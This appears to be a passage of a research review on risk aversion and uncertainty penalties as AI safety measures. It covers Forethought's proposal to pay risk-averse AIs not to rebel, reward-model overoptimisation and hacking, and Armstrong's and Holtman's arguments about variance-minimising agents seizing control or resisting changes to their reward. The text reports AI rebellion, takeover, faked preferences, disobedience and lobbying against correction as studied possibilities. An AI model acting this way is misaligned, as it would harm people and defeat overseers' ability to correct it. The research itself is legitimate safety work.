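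Repetition doesn't change the preference either, because the entropic scores of independent gambles add up. At α = 0.01, Samuelson's bet (an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200) is worth about −$36 to the AI, and a hundred such bets together are worth about −$3,554, so it refuses both. For the same reason, many copies of the AI that face similar gambles have no reason to agree to take them all.

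This makes the AI a poor investor, which Forethought counts as an advantage because an AI that avoids risky assets can't easily grow rich enough to take over. Forethought also argues that a reflective AI would have little reason to abandon the preference. A CARA agent maximises an expected utility, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

### When no payment is enough

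The formula for the price has no solution when q is at least as large as p. An AI that considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment will rebel whatever it is offered, so the proposal fails for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning.

Forethought expects less powerful AIs to come first, possibly as earlier stages of the same training run. Such an AI might suspect that an apparent chance to take over is a test. Developers could pay it to reveal its goals or to do safety research that helps them align its successors. If a task would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, the AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99 to do it, while a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe.

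Developers would also have to raise p. They can do this by building up a record of paying, making public commitments and setting up a trust with a legal duty to honour reasonable requests. But they control nearly everything the AI sees, so it may doubt this evidence, and any fake offers made in tests would weaken its trust in real ones. Outsiders might make offers too, but they couldn't make up for low credibility by offering more. For example, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to a 50% chance of the universe from anyone else.

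### Objections about goals and catastrophes

An AI may value resources only for what they can buy. If each dollar buys one paperclip, a rational, well-informed AI that values paperclips in proportion to their number must be risk-neutral about dollars. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that the goals would change, since false beliefs or irrational choices would hurt the AI's performance elsewhere in training. It also recommends paying the AI in real resources, because an AI could be risk-averse about points on a scoreboard and still gamble everything for paperclips.

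By the same argument, risk aversion about resources conflicts with good goals. If resources convert steadily into human welfare, an AI that is risk-averse about resources must also be risk-averse about welfare. It might then reject a plan that would almost certainly help many people because of a tiny chance of harm. At α = 0.01, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain has a utility above 1, so a 1 in 100 million chance of that loss outweighs near-certain gains of any size. Forethought accepts that such an AI might disobey instructions that slightly raise the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates.

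Part of the reply is that the risk aversion should cover only the AI's own resources. Traders are cautious with their own money, but hedge funds pay them in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. An AI paid in a similar way could run a company or work on hard problems without being timid on its employer's behalf. Forethought also advises against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints, and prefers an AI that follows instructions within limits. CARA still conflicts with that goal, so developers who want an AI to pursue good outcomes for their own sake would have to give up either the failsafe or the unlimited goal.

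Risk aversion might also redirect an AI's efforts towards preventing disasters, including by seizing control. Forethought answers that a CARA agent cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. An extra $394 makes the exponential term about fifty times smaller, even after a huge loss. Suppose there is a 20% risk of catastrophe that only a successful rebellion would remove. Rebelling leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe with no payment to soften it. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of that outcome and a 10.2% chance of a catastrophe softened by payment, and the AI still prefers to cooperate. (A related worry is that it would seize control to make the long-run future less variable.)

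The same reasoning limits disobedience. If the AI is more than 50% sure of receiving and spending its pay during a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that about double the risk of one. At 90%, it will accept a tenfold increase. But when the initial risk is very small, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would need to be more than 99.9% sure to follow it. Forethought acknowledges that this part is unsolved. The argument also assumes that money can still buy what the AI cares about during the catastrophe.

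### Training the preference

The simplest training uses hypothetical choices. Forethought also describes a version with real prizes, in which the AI chooses between small lotteries and keeps its winnings, and a method that adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. The second method sets the payments so that the utility of the AI's wealth rises in proportion to its total reward G:

1 − exp(−αw) = cG

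Here c is a small constant, and the AI starts with no money. With α = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the AI is paid $11 for a total reward of 1, $69 for 5 and $230 for 9. Pay rises faster than reward, so an AI that maximised its expected pay would gamble too much and earn less reward on average. Training for a higher expected reward therefore also trains the AI towards the intended utility function. The method works only if at least three different total rewards are possible, because with two, every AI that prefers more money tries to make the higher one as likely as possible.

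A misaligned AI that understands its situation could fake risk aversion until it has a real chance to rebel. Forethought hopes to instil risk aversion before the AI is capable of faking it. It cites an experiment in which a single pass over 32 examples taught the language model GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices. This is evidence that training can change a model's answers quickly, but a model that was faking risk aversion would give the same answers.

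### From small prizes to enormous ones

Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, but the failsafe has to work for enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley, tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on hypothetical choices between a safe "Cooperate" option and a riskier one with an astronomically large prize.

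Before training, the model chose to cooperate 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, as did a variant that included questions with tied options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals, raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in Qwen models of other sizes and in Gemma and Llama models.

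The learned preference carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but the best versions still chose the risky option about 30% of the time. If each choice were an independent chance to rebel, such a model would cooperate ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the preference instead of demonstrating it. They wrote several short "constitutions" of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and specified constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01. One copy of a model had a constitution in its prompt and acted as the teacher. A second copy, without the constitution, wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations, and training moved its word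 probabilities towards the teacher's. None of the situations used the benchmark's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

In one benchmark question, the model has $70,000 and can take either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it takes fails, it loses everything. The mean gain is $14,280 for the first option and $678,800 for the second. With α = 0.01, the first option is correct because losing $70,000 is so bad that only the probability of that loss matters. A model could answer this correctly just by avoiding the likelier loss, so the researchers also used questions in which the correct choice is to accept a good gamble.

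The character-trained models did about as well on the main benchmark as models trained directly on its format. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or by having the model act through a software tool. Averaged over four such tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the directly trained models. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The Qwen results come from the best of twelve constitutions, so selection may have inflated them. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference, which suggests that it learned general risk avoidance rather than the intended degree of risk aversion.

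Constitutions that described the model's character worked better than those that gave it procedures, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. But all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards, which could make delayed payment expensive. Forethought proposes paying for hard-to-judge research years later, once people can evaluate it. Matching the $394 offer with a payment five years later would take about $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year, and nearly $3,000 at 50%.

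### The risk attitudes of current models

Ordinary training already affects how models treat risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026), Sun, Min and colleagues tested whether a model's caution is stable across tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone, assessed the urgency of patients' conditions and invested money. Each participant also rated the danger from 0 to 100, so the researchers could distinguish caution from a high estimate of the danger. Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models' risk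 attitudes covered a narrower range than the people's. The researchers measured caution at a given level of perceived danger, so the study doesn't show how a model's choices change as the prizes grow.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured this directly. They offered models a choice between a guaranteed payment and a hypothetical coin toss that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its mean, and varied the guaranteed payment to find the amount at which each model switched between the two. The table shows how far that amount fell below the mean, alongside the values that exponential utility would give.

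| Model or utility function | Discount at a mean of $10 | Discount at a mean of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Exponential utility, α = 0.01 | 1.25% | 50% |
| Exponential utility, α = 0.000001 | 0% | 43% |

All four frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, but by much less than either utility function requires. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the groups differ, but they suggest that the frontier models may be copying human habits from their training data, or that safety training makes them more careful when more is at stake.

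Newer models are mostly closer to risk neutrality than older ones. Offered a coin toss between 20 tokens and nothing, GPT-4.1 switched to a guaranteed amount at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. GPT-5.6's result counts as risk-neutral because the scale moves in whole tokens. Many newer models calculate the expected value and act on it regardless of the scenario. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with strong risk aversion in six of the realistic scenarios, most of all in one about how many decisions an AI could make without human review.

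The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models they tested treated recipients differently, and all five were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3, for example, switched at 7.76 tokens for a person and 9.60 for itself. Forethought wants the opposite, an AI that is cautious with its own resources but takes whatever risks its user wants with the user's.

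## Uncertainty penalties in trained systems: gains and confident errors

Engineers often train a policy against a learned substitute because real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. A robot can practise inside a neural network that predicts how its body will move, and a language model can practise against a reward model instead of human judges. The substitute is usually accurate where it had plenty of training data and less accurate elsewhere. Training raises the policy's predicted score, whether through real improvements or overestimates, so the policy drifts towards behaviour that the substitute overestimates. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the search covers far more options and leads away from the training data.

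A penalty on ensemble disagreement steers the policy away from options the models misjudge, provided the models make different errors. Suppose four models each estimate the value of three options, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5.

| Option | True value | The four predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Disputed | 3 | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
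| Shared error | 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If only the first two options exist, an agent that maximises the mean picks the disputed one, and the penalty corrects the mistake. The penalty fails on the third option because all four models overestimate it in the same way. Their predictions are high and agree, so the agent picks it at any penalty weight. A heavier penalty only makes the disputed option less attractive, so the main overestimates that can still mislead the policy are the ones the models share.

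### Penalties on imagined experience

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't test actions in the environment. Many methods first train a world-model, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. They then train the policy on sequences of steps simulated by the world-model. Two influential methods from 2020 penalise uncertainty in these sequences. MOPO subtracts λ times the uncertainty from every simulated reward. MOReL ends a simulated sequence with a large negative reward as soon as the ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

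In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained a world model on records of an expert controller that made the robot walk at commanded speeds. Five separate output networks each predicted the next observation, and the researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of the networks' mean predictions. This variance rose along with the actual prediction error as the model predicted further ahead from its own output.

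The researchers then trained policies with different penalty weights. With weights of 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in imagination but failed under the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or couldn't walk at all. With weights of 2 or more, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1 produced a policy that walked well, and its imagined reward predicted its real performance well.

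The usable range was therefore narrow, with failures on both sides within a factor of two of the best weight. The imagined reward can't be used to find that range, because it was high for the weights that were too small. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight may need adjusting for each task. Ni and colleagues tuned their own settings by testing finished policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. Choosing a weight this way requires the real trials that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

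Li and colleagues also compared their method with versions without the penalty, in simulations of a robot arm, a humanoid and the four-legged robot. The unpenalised policies coped on the arm when the records covered enough situations, but they led to collisions and falls in walking. The researchers then trained a walking policy on about an hour of records from the physical robot, and it worked on the hardware. Those records contained no falls or collisions, so the world-model only had to be accurate for ordinary walking, and the penalty discouraged the policy from doing anything else.

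### A penalty is not a limit

A policy penalized for uncertainty can still choose an uncertain action if the expected reward is high enough. Suppose a step has a predicted reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 4. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 2, so taking the step still adds 1 to the policy's total.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested whether such a penalty keeps a robot safe. In their simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without letting the others fall. They trained a policy offline with λ = 0.5 and ran it alone, then with a safety filter that could override its actions. A hard version of the task changed the blocks' size, weight and friction.

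| Task | Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| Normal | yes | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Hard | no | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Hard | yes | 41% | 36% | 23% |

The filter uses the same kind of ensemble disagreement as the penalty, but it treats any step where disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure, like dropping a block. It then estimates whether the robot can still avoid every failure from its current position. The estimate depends on the worst moment of the predicted future, not a sum, so a later reward can't make up for a dangerous step. If the policy's next action would leave too little margin, the filter substitutes a safer one.

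The filter more than halved the failure rate in both versions, but the robot ran out of time much more often. Seo and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty isn't enough for safety. They report only one penalty weight, so a heavier penalty might have caused fewer failures, but judging by the walking robot, it might also have stopped the arm from doing anything useful. Without the penalty, the policy failed to learn any meaningful behaviour.

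The threshold must also be set carefully. Seo and colleagues chose it from held-out records, so that familiar steps would rarely exceed it. In a simpler test, a simulated car had to stay out of a region that never appeared in its training records. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised to 43%.

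The car experiments also show how a world-model can make a confident error. In one example, the training data never showed the car entering a particular obstacle. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. Each imagined picture looked ordinary, so a check for unusual-looking states would miss the error. In the test with the unseen region, a check of this kind recognised only 56% of unsafe states. The ensemble did better because its members predicted the result of a particular action in a particular state, and their predictions differed when that combination was new.

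### When a perfect model makes things worse

If penalties work by correcting errors in the world-model, a perfect model shouldn't need them. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a standard set of simulated running and hopping tasks. They replaced the learned world-model with the true simulator and kept everything else the same. The ensemble's uncertainty is then zero, so every method that penalises it becomes the same unpenalised algorithm.

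The table gives some of their results, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The middle column shows the best existing penalised method, and the last column shows RAVL, which the researchers designed after finding the cause of the failures. "Medium" records come from a partly trained controller, and "medium-expert" records also include an expert's.

| Body and records | Learned model with penalty | True simulator, penalty zero | True simulator, RAVL |
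|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Performance collapsed for the hopper and the walker even though the model had no errors. The cause is that the imagined sequences are short. Offline methods usually start each sequence from a recorded state and stop after a few steps, so that the model's errors don't build up. The agent estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Some states can be reached only at the last step of a sequence. The agent uses the estimated values of these "edge-of-reach" states to update other estimates, but it never acts from these states, so it never corrects their values.

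For example, suppose such a state is worth 50 but the agent's initial estimate is 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, any action that leads there seems to be worth at least 990. The error spreads backwards to earlier states, and the agent learns to head for the edge.

Sims and colleagues support this explanation with two further results. With a learned world-model and no penalty, the agent's value estimates grew so large that the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million to justify them. The rewards it predicted stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. The researchers also reproduced the collapse in a small test world with exact dynamics. Supplying the correct values for the edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states the agent visited in training, fixed the collapse completely.

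Penalties help because ensemble disagreement tends to be larger far from the records, which is also where the edge-of-reach states are. A penalty on world-model uncertainty therefore discourages the policy from going to those states, whether or not the model is wrong about them. Good benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a penalty can raise the score without detecting any errors in the model.

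RAVL is still pessimistic. It trains an ensemble of value estimates and uses the lowest one for the next state, so it applies the minimum to values instead of the world-model's predictions. Sims and colleagues add that the world-models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that other tasks may have both problems. The walking robot appears to show real model error, because the policies with small penalties earned high imagined rewards before they failed.

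### Planning further ahead without a penalty

Ni and colleagues dealt with the same overestimates by making the imagined sequences much longer. After H imagined steps, the target for an action's value is

sum of the H discounted rewards + γ^H × estimated value of the last state

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error in the last estimate still counts for 95% of its size after 5 steps, but for 53% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512. The agent then depends much less on the estimated value and much more on the world-model's rewards.

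The world model's errors build up over long sequences, so Ni and colleagues end a sequence, without penalty, when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the records. In nearly all the longer tasks, a quarter of the sequences ran for at least 64 steps, and in some tasks for at least 512. When they stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, the average score on twelve running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the shorter sequences brought back the overestimates.

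They then added a penalty to their own method, scaling the disagreement so that it averaged 1 over the records. The table shows the average scores.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| The same bodies, narrower records (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
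| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, a penalty barely helped, and it often did harm. But the comparison favours using no penalty (λ = 0), because the researchers had tuned the method's other settings without one and kept them fixed when they added it. Results also varied widely around the averages. With the right weight, a penalty nearly doubled the scores on two hopper tasks, from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium records and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the other. The two tasks needed different weights.

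The unpenalised method was competitive with the best conservative methods but didn't beat them overall. It averaged 80.1 on the twelve running and hopping datasets, while the best conservative method averaged 83.6. Across all the mazes it scored only 28.8, against 64.9 for the best rival that used a world model. It set a new best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant.

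How well it did depended on the records. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with better behaviour and a fair range of situations, and only 3 of 15 with decent behaviour but a narrow range. The walking robot's expert records were similarly narrow, which may be why a penalty mattered so much there. Ni and colleagues suggest adding a penalty back when safety is critical.

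### Ensembles of reward models

Language models can exploit a reward model in the same way. Developers use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning or to pick the highest-scoring of n sampled answers. As this optimisation gets stronger, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers can start to fall. Researchers call this form of reward hacking overoptimisation.

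*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the 2023 paper that argued for taking the minimum, tested the approach with artificial judgements. Coste and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its choices. In some experiments they also made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When the system picked the best of n answers, taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty nearly eliminated overoptimisation and improved the final true score by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

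Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the text sample each model saw. For each task, they then turned every model into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising forum posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source.

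The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more about the answers that optimisation produced. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on the forum and assistant tasks. Models with the same pretraining tended to overestimate the same answers, so an ensemble that varied only the later training was less diverse than it seemed.

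The researchers used single reward models and ensembles of five to pick the best of n summaries of forum posts. A larger reward model then judged the chosen summaries against the original language model's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These figures are for the largest reward models compared, and the ensembles used their members' average score.

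Penalising disagreement added little to this. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, but the plain mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the forum task. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging over more varied models. The policy in *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026), a comparison of three settings, also maximises an ensemble's mean with no uncertainty penalty, so we can't tell from its results whether a penalty would help.

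Taking the minimum of the members' scores also requires the scores to share a zero point, as it did for the robot that planned for the worst of several reward functions. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, so the data determine only the difference between the two scores in a pair. Eisenstein and colleagues set the zero point by training each model to keep the sum of those two scores close to zero.

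Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection did, and it led to clear reward hacking. In many runs, the larger judge's scores fell while the training score rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles that had varied pretraining. But the judge was trained on the same human choices as the reward models, so it could make the same errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that wasn't trained on those choices revealed more reward hacking.

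### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the trained models' answers that the ensembles didn't prevent. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the models' answers were lists. Summaries of forum posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. Summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

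In each case, training against the ensemble produced about the same change as training against its members one at a time. This result is for the average score, not a penalised one, so it isn't direct evidence about a penalty. For lists, training against only three of the five members raised the share to about half, so a stricter rule might have helped. But when all the members give high scores to the same flaw, there is little disagreement to penalise.

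Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers that are hard to rank but underestimate it for answers unlike anything in the training data. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models learned this. None had training data on much longer summaries, so they all extended the pattern in the same direction. Reinforcement learning then produced summaries of that length.

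### Why more members don't help

A larger ensemble can't solve this problem. We can write the score that member i gives an answer as

score = true reward + shared error + individual error

where the individual errors are independent and average zero. As the ensemble grows, the individual errors cancel out of the average, which approaches the true reward plus the shared error. The disagreement between members depends only on how far each score is from the average. The shared error is the same in both, so it drops out of the subtraction. A penalty based on these differences therefore can't respond to the shared error itself, however many members there are.

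Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If the members' errors are unbiased, then as the ensemble grows, a language model trained on it approaches the performance it would have with the true reward. But the reward hacking persists if the members share errors. The researchers present this as an explanation of what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

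Their analysis starts from the earlier formula for the best policy, which weights each answer by exp(score/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original language model. An error shared by all the reward models therefore multiplies an answer's odds by exp(error/β). For example, suppose the original model writes plain answers 90% of the time and lists 10% of the time. Plain answers have a true reward of 1 and lists have a true reward of 0, but every reward model overrates lists by 2. The table shows how often the trained model writes a list.

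| Price β | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the ensemble | Average true reward with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 23% | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 86% | 0.14 |

The average true reward was 0.9 before training, so training on the ensemble made the answers worse, and stronger optimisation made them much worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. A high β limits the damage from any error, whether or not the ensemble members share it, but it also limits real improvement.

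They also show that the change in true reward equals a covariance that can be calculated before training. Each answer has a multiplier, exp(score/β), scaled so that its average under the original model is 1. The change in true reward is the covariance between this scaled multiplier and the true reward. In the example with β = 0.25, the scaled multiplier is 0.16 for plain answers and 8.6 for lists. Training makes lists more common, and lists have the lower true reward, so the covariance is −0.76. The calculation requires the true reward, so in practice it depends on trusted judgements of a sample of the original model's answers.

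### Discounting rewards that people disagree about

A penalty on disagreement can still reduce shared errors if disagreement and shared errors tend to occur together. For example, unfamiliar answers may have both large shared errors and large individual ones. The individual errors cause disagreement, so the penalty would also discourage answers with large shared errors, even though disagreement doesn't measure them.

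Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this assumption explicitly and adds a second warning signal. The method measures how much an ensemble of value estimates disagrees and how much people differ in the rewards they assign to the same action. It gives less weight to a reward when either kind of disagreement is high. Two settings control how strongly each kind counts, and therefore how much reward the agent gives up for caution.

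Singha tested the method in small grid worlds and on simulated hopping and walking bodies, and compared it with nine other algorithms. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. When Singha added 10% to 30% random noise to the ratings, the method's safety violations stayed close to zero, while those of the other methods rose almost in proportion to the noise. The method remained competitive on tasks whose reward was already correct, where discounting can only lower performance. The ratings came from three simulated annotators, so the experiments don't show how well disagreement between real people would work as a signal.

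The guarantee also depends on Singha's assumption that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. This bound is useful only if errors are small wherever both the models and the people agree. The overlong forum summaries are a likely counterexample, because the reward models all favoured them and nobody had rated summaries of that length.

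## Reducing variance by controlling the world

A penalty on the spread of outcomes can misdirect an agent even when its estimates are right, because the agent can raise its score by making the outcomes less variable. Designers often want the agent to do this, just as a factory manager keeps spare parts in stock so that a broken machine doesn't stop production. But the score rises however the agent removes the variation, and much of the variation comes from people, so the agent can also raise its score by limiting what people do.

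### A variance penalty hidden in a target

The agent doesn't need an explicit penalty to behave this way. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that builds widgets. It can build them conventionally, build them more efficiently, invent new methods, dominate the widget industry, or take over the world and devote it to widgets. If it is meant to make as many widgets as possible, taking over the world is the best option. An obvious precaution is to ask for only N widgets, a number that conventional production already achieves.

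Suppose the AI's utility is −(w − N)², where w is the number of widgets it makes. Machines break and deliveries arrive late, so w is uncertain. Its distance from the target has two parts:

w − N = (w − E[w]) + (E[w] − N)

The first part is the chance deviation from average output, and the second is the fixed gap between average output and the target. Squaring the sum gives both squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the chance deviation does, which leaves

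expected utility = −(E[w] − N)² − Var(w)

Once average output is on target, the first term is zero and the AI can gain only by reducing the variance. The target therefore implicitly contains a variance penalty with a weight of 1.

For example, suppose N is 1,000 and conventional production averages 1,000 widgets with a standard deviation of 30. Its expected utility is −900. A method that always yields exactly 971 widgets scores −841, so the AI prefers it to conventional production.

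Armstrong notes that the square isn't essential, because any utility function that peaks at N curves downwards around the peak, which penalises spread. A target range weakens the incentive to reduce variance but doesn't remove it. If any output from 950 to 1,050 has a utility of 1 and any other output has a utility of 0, normally distributed output with a standard deviation of 25 misses the range 4.6% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, it misses less than one time in a million, so reducing the variance further would gain almost nothing.

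### From spare capacity to control over people

Armstrong suggests that the AI might build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove anyone who might get in the way. Few nations would tolerate an AI that limited their power, so the people removed could include most of humanity.

Each step requires a separate assumption. Suppose the variance of 900 comes from three independent sources: 500 from breakdowns, 300 from unreliable suppliers and 100 from other people's decisions, such as strikes and new regulations.

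| Step | Variance left | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Build spare capacity | 400 | The utility function ignores what the capacity costs |
| Control the suppliers | 100 | The AI can gain control, and large stocks would not work as well |
| Control everyone else | 0 | The utility function ignores people's interests, and the attempt is very unlikely to fail |

A human manager would also build some spare capacity, but would stop when it cost more than it saved. The AI has no such stopping point because its utility depends only on widgets. If the utility function also subtracted 150 for seizing control of people, removing a variance of 100 would not be worth it. One commenter on Armstrong's post asks why the objective would leave out anything people care about. Another replies that nobody yet knows how to express all of that in mathematics or code.

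The argument also assumes that a takeover attempt is very unlikely to fail. If the AI's operators stopped the attempt and shut the AI down before it made any widgets, its utility would be −1,000,000. With a variance of only 100 left to remove, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000. If the AI is less sure of success, it does better by keeping larger stocks and leaving people alone.

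Another commenter points out that the AI must also consider rivals. A 1% chance that a rival AI or state takes over and stops all production would lower expected utility by about 10,000. If taking over would remove that threat, the AI would accept about a 1% chance of failure. Armstrong's argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that is almost certain to succeed, or one that expects somebody else to take over if it doesn't take over itself.

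The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a related example in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the outcome is already settled but the AI is still uncertain about it. The AI wants only ten paperclips and has apparently made them. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the chapter, the AI always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. If its utility is 1 for ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. Raising this probability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009, while stopping adds nothing.

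The AI could therefore keep building equipment to check its work. This would reduce its own ignorance rather than chance in the world. The example also assumes that effort carries no penalty. If continuing carried a penalty of 0.002, the AI would stop at 99.9% certainty, since complete certainty could add only 0.001.

### Pressure on people to be predictable

A variance penalty can affect people long before an AI is able to take over. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, describes an agent that runs a car factory and loses reward if the expected standard deviation of its output is too high. Holtman sees advantages in this penalty because it gives the agent a reason to gather information and discourages gambles that raise average production but make it erratic.

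But people whose behaviour affects the factory add to the spread, so the agent also has an incentive to pressure them to be more predictable. Holtman compares this to road safety engineering, which uses obvious and subtle signals to make drivers more predictable. The agent's pressure could become strong enough to be incompatible with human freedom or dignity.

Holtman's remedy is to change the penalty through an input terminal, which lets authorised people replace the agent's reward function. An ordinary agent would have a reason to prevent a change that lowers its expected reward. Holtman's agent therefore receives compensation when the change happens:

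compensation = value under the old function − value under the new function

Each value is the total future reward the agent would expect if it kept that function. The agent expects the same total whether or not people make the change, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

In a simulated car factory, the agent could give up a tenth of its production in a step to lobby against a switch from petrol to electric cars. Without compensation, it lobbied in every setting where lobbying could delay the switch, but with compensation it never lobbied.

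The compensation removes the agent's motive to influence how people use the terminal, but not its motive to influence the rest of their behaviour. The remedy therefore works only if people notice the pressure and are still free to respond to it. Holtman also lists ways the terminal might fail, such as the agent dismantling it for spare parts, and warns that people may not survive discovering some flaws in a reward function.

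### An agent that ignores variance

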